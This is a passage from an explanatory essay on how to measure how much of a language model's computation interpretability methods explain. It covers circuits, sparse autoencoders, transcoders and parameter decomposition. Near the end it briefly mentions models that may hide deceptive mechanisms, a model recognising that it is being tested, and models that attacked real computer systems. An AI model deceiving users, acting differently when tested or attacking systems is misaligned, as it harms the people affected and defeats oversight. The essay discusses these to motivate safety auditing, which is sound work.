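| Random edges | 11% | 8.3 | 4% |
| All | 100% | 3.5 | 100% |

The two circuits' sizes sum to 14% of the edges, but they share 3%, so their union has 11%. Their separate recoveries sum to 50%, but the joint run recovers only 40%. The 40% is the figure to report, alongside the size of the union and the 4% that random edges recover. If a third circuit raised the total to 45%, we could credit it with five percentage points, though adding the circuits in a different order could change that credit without changing the total.

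Real circuits would probably do much worse than this. Most of the GPT-2 small circuits that Hanna and colleagues tested have near-zero faithfulness outside their own tasks. The test is also stricter than the published ones. Averages over general text no longer carry the information that a name or a year comes next, so a circuit would have to supply it.

The candidate meets all seven requirements, but it still has serious weaknesses.

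A component can be included in U without anyone understanding what it does. Adding the first MLP layer, for example, would probably reduce the loss sharply without improving anyone's understanding of the model. The penalty for size only partly limits this, because some small parts of the model have a large effect on the loss.

The loss measures how well predictions match the text, so a union circuit could reach the full model's loss while making different predictions. We could avoid this by replacing the loss with the KL divergence from the full model, but that metric reacts strongly to tokens to which both the circuit and the model assign very low probability.

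Some published circuits also can't be tested on general text as they are defined. The IOI circuit includes its duplicate token heads only at the second mention of the subject, and most text has no such position. We would have to include the heads at every position, and that would be a different circuit from the one Wang and colleagues tested.

### How well an unexplained subgraph can score

The existing measure most similar to the candidate shows how serious the first weakness is. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) asked how small a part of a language model can reproduce its output on ordinary text. They used ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and 5,000 passages of about 40 words each from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

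They divide the model finely, with a separate edge for what each head moves from one token to another. A prompt of 100 tokens gives a model with 32 layers of 32 heads about five million edges. Their method starts at the last token in the last layer and works backwards. At each step it adds the available edge that contributes the largest share of its target's input, until it reaches a fixed budget. Edges outside the chosen subgraph carry zero.

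To compare outputs, they use the total variation distance,

½ Σ | P(y) − Q(y) |,

where P is the full model's distribution over the next token, Q is the subgraph's, and the sum is over the whole vocabulary. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common, so it needs no baseline to give it a range. Kervadec and colleagues prefer it to the KL divergence, which very unlikely tokens can dominate.

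About 0.1% of the edges were enough to recover the model's most likely token. A subgraph with 1% of the edges recovered the top 40% to 60% of the model's probability. Going beyond 60% took roughly ten times as many edges. The smallest subgraphs seem to capture simple statistics, such as how common each word is.

Kervadec and colleagues use general text, a metric over the whole output, one ablation method, and a curve of error against circuit size. Their random baseline is also better than drawing edges uniformly. It always keeps the connections that carry the residual stream forward, and it favours MLP edges because attention edges are so numerous that a uniform draw would hardly ever include an MLP layer. Random unions in the candidate measure would need a similar correction.

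But the method picks a new subgraph for every passage, and nobody has interpreted any of them. Its results therefore don't measure how much researchers understand, even though the subgraphs recover about half of each model's output. The results are better used as a standard for circuits that people have explained. If a union circuit with 1% of the edges recovers much less than an automatically chosen subgraph of the same size, then either its parts are not the important ones or a fixed set of edges can't match one that changes with every passage.

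### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) sets out a common protocol for testing circuits. It fixes the prompts, the corrupted version of each prompt, the metric and the ablation, which removes most of the differences between published scores. It measures normalised faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. To compare circuits made of different units, it counts a component as all of its outgoing edges, and a neuron as the corresponding fraction of them.

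One of the benchmark's two scores for circuits is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size. The other is the area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1:

CMD = ∫ | 1 − f(k) | dk, for k from 0 to 1.

CMD stands for circuit–model distance, k is the share of edges kept, and f(k) is the faithfulness at that size. A CMD of 0 is best. CMD penalizes overshoot as much as shortfall, so components that work against the task matter too.

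On IOI in GPT-2 small, the best methods for finding circuits reach a CMD of 0.02 to 0.03, and random edges get 0.75. The benchmark estimates the area by joining the measured points with straight lines. If random circuits had a faithfulness of 0 at every size up to half of the model's edges, the CMD would be exactly 0.75. So even a random half of GPT-2 small's edges probably does almost nothing for this task.

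The benchmark penalizes size only mildly, because small circuits take up little of the horizontal axis. Suppose one method's circuits score 0 below 2% of the edges and are perfect from 2% on, while another's become perfect only at 10%. Their CMDs would be 0.014 and 0.074, a small difference given that the second method needs circuits five times as large.

Mueller and colleagues designed these scores to rank methods of finding circuits, and say they mean to shift attention away from individual circuits. A low CMD means that a method finds good circuits for a task, but it doesn't measure how much of the model those circuits cover together, because the benchmark never merges circuits for different tasks. There would be little to merge for GPT-2 small, which gets 92% of the IOI prompts right but no more than 10% on the benchmark's other tasks (arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school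 science).

A common protocol also has to use one type of ablation, although the choice can reverse the ranking of methods. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore report six checks for each circuit instead of a single score. These describe one circuit more fully, but provide no single quantity that could serve as a total.

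### Loss recovered by sparse autoencoders

Attention heads and MLP layers perform many unrelated functions, so some researchers look for smaller units. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates a model's activation as a sum of a few features, chosen from many thousands it has learned. Ideally each feature has one meaning, such as "inside brackets". To test an autoencoder, researchers replace the original activation with its reconstruction and measure the model's loss on general text. Many papers then report the loss recovered, using the same formula as the candidate measure, with the loss after zero ablation of that activation as the baseline.

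This baseline is very easy to beat. Suppose the full model has a loss of 3.5 and the reconstruction raises it to 4.0. The recovery depends on which loss counts as zero recovery. All numbers here are invented except the first baseline, which follows from the vocabulary size.

| Model that counts as 0% | Its loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Gives every token the same probability | 10.8 | 93% |
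| Knows only how common each token is | 7.5 | 88% |
| Also uses the previous token | 5.5 | 75% |

Zero ablation may leave a model about as bad as the first of these, because it destroys everything that passes through the activation. In a 2024 discussion on *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Leo Gao, who has trained sparse autoencoders at OpenAI, said this baseline gives "misleadingly big numbers". The candidate measure has the same weakness. Its example sets 0% recovery at the empty circuit's loss of 8.5. Setting it at 7.5 instead lowers the union's recovery from 40% to 25%, and that of random edges from 4% to −20%.

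Even with a better baseline, equal steps in loss don't represent equal amounts of ability. Bushnaq points out that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because lowering an already low loss takes far more training. A better measure would be the computing power needed to train a model to the same loss. By that measure, inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the original computing power. That was the effect of an autoencoder in a single layer, and a circuit made of features needs autoencoders in many layers at once. Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, replied that the conversion is difficult because the right curve for a given model is hard to find. He prefers to report the plain change in loss.

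Researchers who build circuits from these features usually add error nodes to supply the missing information. An error node holds the difference between the true activation and its reconstruction, so the model's output is exact again, but people can't interpret what the node holds. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, removing these nodes severely disrupts the model, so the interpretable part of the circuit depends on them.

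An attempt to explain whole predictions of GPT-2 small with such features failed before the question of total coverage arose. The method calculated how strongly each feature affected the loss on a prompt, kept the strongest features in each layer and used gradients to estimate how they influenced one another. If the resulting graph had explained a prediction, its last and strongest feature should at least have pointed to the right token.

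| Prompt | Model's top prediction | Tokens that the strongest feature promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ) | Closing brackets and forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | Jordan | Various surnames that go with "Michael" |
| Make America Great | Again | Capitalised transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | question | "Question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | hello | "Code" |

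The researchers counted only the first and fourth features as correct. Of the three features that most influenced each of these, two had no clear meaning and the third promoted casual exclamations. The graphs showed which features mattered for a prediction, but not why the model made it.

The researchers attribute the problem to each autoencoder approximating the model at a single point, because these approximations don't combine into an explanation of the whole run. This is plausible, but results from five prompts and one algorithm can't rule out poor features or wrong gradient estimates as the cause.

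### Circuit tracing with cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder uses a small number of active features to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, rather than to copy an activation. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder to build a replacement model, in which transcoder features replace every MLP layer at once.

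The replacement model allows a direct test of joint coverage. For an 18-layer language model, the best version predicted the same top token as the original on 50% of prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, since Ameisen and colleagues used only those where the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence. Goodfire, an interpretability company, repeated the work on GPT-2 small in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. Goodfire's transcoder has 589,824 features, of which about 79 are active at a time, and reaches 59% token accuracy.

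The choice of prompts matters here as much as it does for circuits. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters agrees with the original on 98.7% of tokens in a small set of prompts for the paper's own tasks. The difference from 59% may reflect the prompts, the models or the transcoders.

For GPT-2 small, the 59% is probably the closest thing to a joint coverage score, since one set of features has to work in all 12 layers at once. But it covers only the MLP layers. The replacement model keeps the original attention heads, and the method doesn't explain why a head attends where it does. For IOI, this leaves out the central step, in which the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John".

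The IOI circuit explains heads, and the transcoder replaces MLP layers. The IOI test left all 12 MLP layers running and the replacement test left all 144 heads running, so neither score measures how well the explained heads and the transcoder features would work together without the rest of the model.

#### Replacement and completeness scores

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error nodes to the replacement model and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation at their original values. The output then matches the original exactly, so it can't serve as evidence of coverage. They measure how much the result relies on the error nodes with two other scores:

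- The replacement score is the share of all influence from the prompt to the output that travels through features the whole way, without passing through an error node.
- The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or from the prompt itself, averaged over nodes according to their influence on the output.

The second score, completeness, is more lenient because partly explained paths still count in part. Suppose every node gets 90% of its input from features or the prompt and 10% from error nodes. The completeness score is then 0.9. But along a chain of five such steps, only 0.9⁵ of the influence avoids error nodes, so the replacement score is about 0.59.

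Published results show a gap of about this size. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902 for Qwen3-8B, averaged over 100 prompts. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports about 0.8 and 0.95 for GPT-2 and a small Llama model. From the same graphs, one could describe Qwen3-8B as 62% or 90% explained, depending on the score.

The method in *Cross-Layer TopK* sets one limit on the number of active features across all layers, instead of giving each layer the same limit. The features still fail to reproduce about 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs. The middle layers are the hardest to reproduce. When every layer had the same limit, the unexplained share was 5% to 12% in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. The shared limit lowered it in those middle layers by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. An average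 over layers therefore hides how much variance is unexplained in the middle of the model.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) treats the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction, meaning how well the features reproduce the MLP outputs. It argues that literal replacement is what matters, so the substitute should account for the model's behaviour without error nodes and respond to internal changes as the original does. By this standard, token agreement and KL divergence are the relevant measures, and replacement scores in the 0.9s matter little.

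#### Greater-than by two methods

Goodfire chose the greater-than task because Hanna and colleagues had already worked out what the MLP layers do. On "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the transcoder did produce features for larger numbers. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" is in layer 8 and activates before large years in a list of dates.

But the feature hardly depends on the start year. It can promote 62 even when the war began in 90, whereas the neurons in the original study favour years after the start year and suppress earlier ones. Another feature acts only when the start year is between 6 and 14. Many such narrow features might together produce the comparison. Goodfire also looked at each feature's effect in isolation, which may hide how they combine.

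GPT-2 small now has two partial descriptions of the same task, one in terms of heads and MLP layers and one in terms of transcoder features. Their union would count the same computation twice under different names, so matching components by name, as we did with heads 5.5 and 6.9, wouldn't reveal the overlap.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition avoids error nodes by dividing up the weights instead of the activations. It writes a weight matrix W as a sum of parts,

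W = W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ,

and trains the parts so that the model needs only a few of them on any one input. Because the parts must sum to the original weights, nothing is left over. Each part also counts once, however many tasks use it. This gives coverage a natural denominator, which circuits made of heads lack.

Any arbitrary division of W adds up to W, so the sum alone doesn't make the parts meaningful. It also doesn't make their effects additive, because two parts can be redundant or depend on each other.

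Research on parameter decomposition may be more useful for the way it tests parts. In a large graph, a search can find a few components that give the right answer because the errors from ablating everything else happen to cancel. Researchers report this kind of problem when they prune graphs of language models. To address it, they ablate random subsets of the supposedly unnecessary parts during training, instead of always ablating all of them. If those parts really are unnecessary, the output should stay the same whichever of them are removed.

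Later versions use an adversary, a second optimisation process that searches for the most damaging subset. The same subset must be used for a whole batch of inputs, because a subset optimised for each input could exploit random noise and make even a correct explanation fail.

The candidate measure could include this test. We would ablate everything outside the union circuit, then many different subsets of those outside components, and report the worst result. That would make it much harder for a circuit to score well by coincidence, though it still wouldn't test whether anyone understands the circuit.

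### Models trained to have small circuits

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI tried to make the model itself simpler by training transformers in which only a small fraction of the weights are nonzero, so each component has few connections. They then extracted a circuit for each task by replacing the activations outside it with their averages over the training text. These circuits were smaller than those of ordinary models with the same loss on the task.

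Every circuit in such a model has the same reference distribution, so a union of circuits would have one fixed set of replacement values. This is an important advantage for a coverage measure, because the IOI and greater-than circuits don't share such a set.

A later replication largely confirmed that the circuits are smaller, but gave strong reasons to doubt that they are faithful. In one test, the researcher invented a rule the model had never learned. The next word should be "is" after a prompt with a man's name and "when" after a prompt with a woman's name. The extraction method found a circuit of about 30 units that followed this rule more than 95% of the time. A real task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 units. So the method can find a circuit for a behaviour that the full model doesn't have.

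A second test used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the answer is "him". The prompts used to find circuits always named two people of different genders, so a circuit could succeed by predicting the pronoun that doesn't fit the second name. Of 100 attempts, 77 produced a circuit with a low loss, but many of these failed completely when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on those same-gender prompts, counting only "him" and "her", so it can't have relied on this shortcut.

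Part of the cause is the final normalisation, which amplifies the signal that remains after an ablation, so a circuit that contributes only a little to the right answer can look sufficient. When the researcher held the normalisation at its original values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss, but they didn't always generalise better.

The replication used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits than ablating with averages, as the original work did. The original circuits may therefore be more faithful than these. The invented rule is still a good test for any coverage measure. If the extraction method can also find circuits for behaviours the model doesn't have, finding one for a real task is weak evidence. Even perfect results would describe these specially trained models, not GPT-2 small.

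### Estimates from under 0.01% to nearly all

Without an agreed measure, experts can give very different estimates of how much researchers understand about models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that we can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. According to the essay, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer of an improved version of an early image model are easily interpretable. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center responded that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

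The two estimates probably measure different things. Someone can recognise what makes each neuron active without knowing how thousands of neurons combine to produce an answer. The share of neurons with a readable meaning could therefore be close to 100% while the share of computation explained is close to 0%. Neither side has a test of its estimate that the other accepts.

Goodfire has also published a result that looks more like the candidate measure. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a language model raised its loss by only 2.9%. This relates loss to size, but the 2.9% is a fraction of the full model's loss, not of the gap between a baseline and the full model. The result also shows that few neurons matter at a time, which reduces the task of explaining them but doesn't complete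 it.

### Is a coverage figure worth having?

Supporters of full reverse-engineering need something like coverage because they want to make claims that require knowing what all of a model does, such as that it contains no hidden mechanism for deceiving its users. A perfect explanation of IOI can't support that claim, because the mechanism could be somewhere else. In their post, testingthewaters recalls that one purpose of this research was to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone sees it. Studying separate circuits starts from behaviours that people have already noticed, so it is poorly suited to that.

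Others think that circuits and similar tools are worth having if they help researchers answer particular questions. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and would judge progress by results on test tasks. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda discussed an audit in which Anthropic studied whether its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model could tell that it was being tested. A simple difference between activations helped in that audit, without a nearly complete understanding of the model.

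Anthropic has since made a similar move. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now favours work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. Another is that the team needs to investigate incidents in which models attacked real computer systems. Investigators try to find out what a model was representing when it acted, and they can succeed even if most of the model remains unexplained.

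These decisions are good evidence that interpretability can be useful without a coverage figure. They aren't evidence that a model can be called understood without one, and neither team claims that it can. Explaining one incident correctly doesn't require accounting for the rest of the model, as a claim about everything the model might do would.

Even a high score on the candidate measure would support that second claim only weakly, because the score is an average. Suppose a harmful behaviour affects one token in a million, and omitting its mechanism from the union circuit raises the loss on that token by 10. The average loss rises by 0.00001. With the gap of 5.0 from the invented example, the loss recovered falls by 0.0002 percentage points, which is too little to notice.
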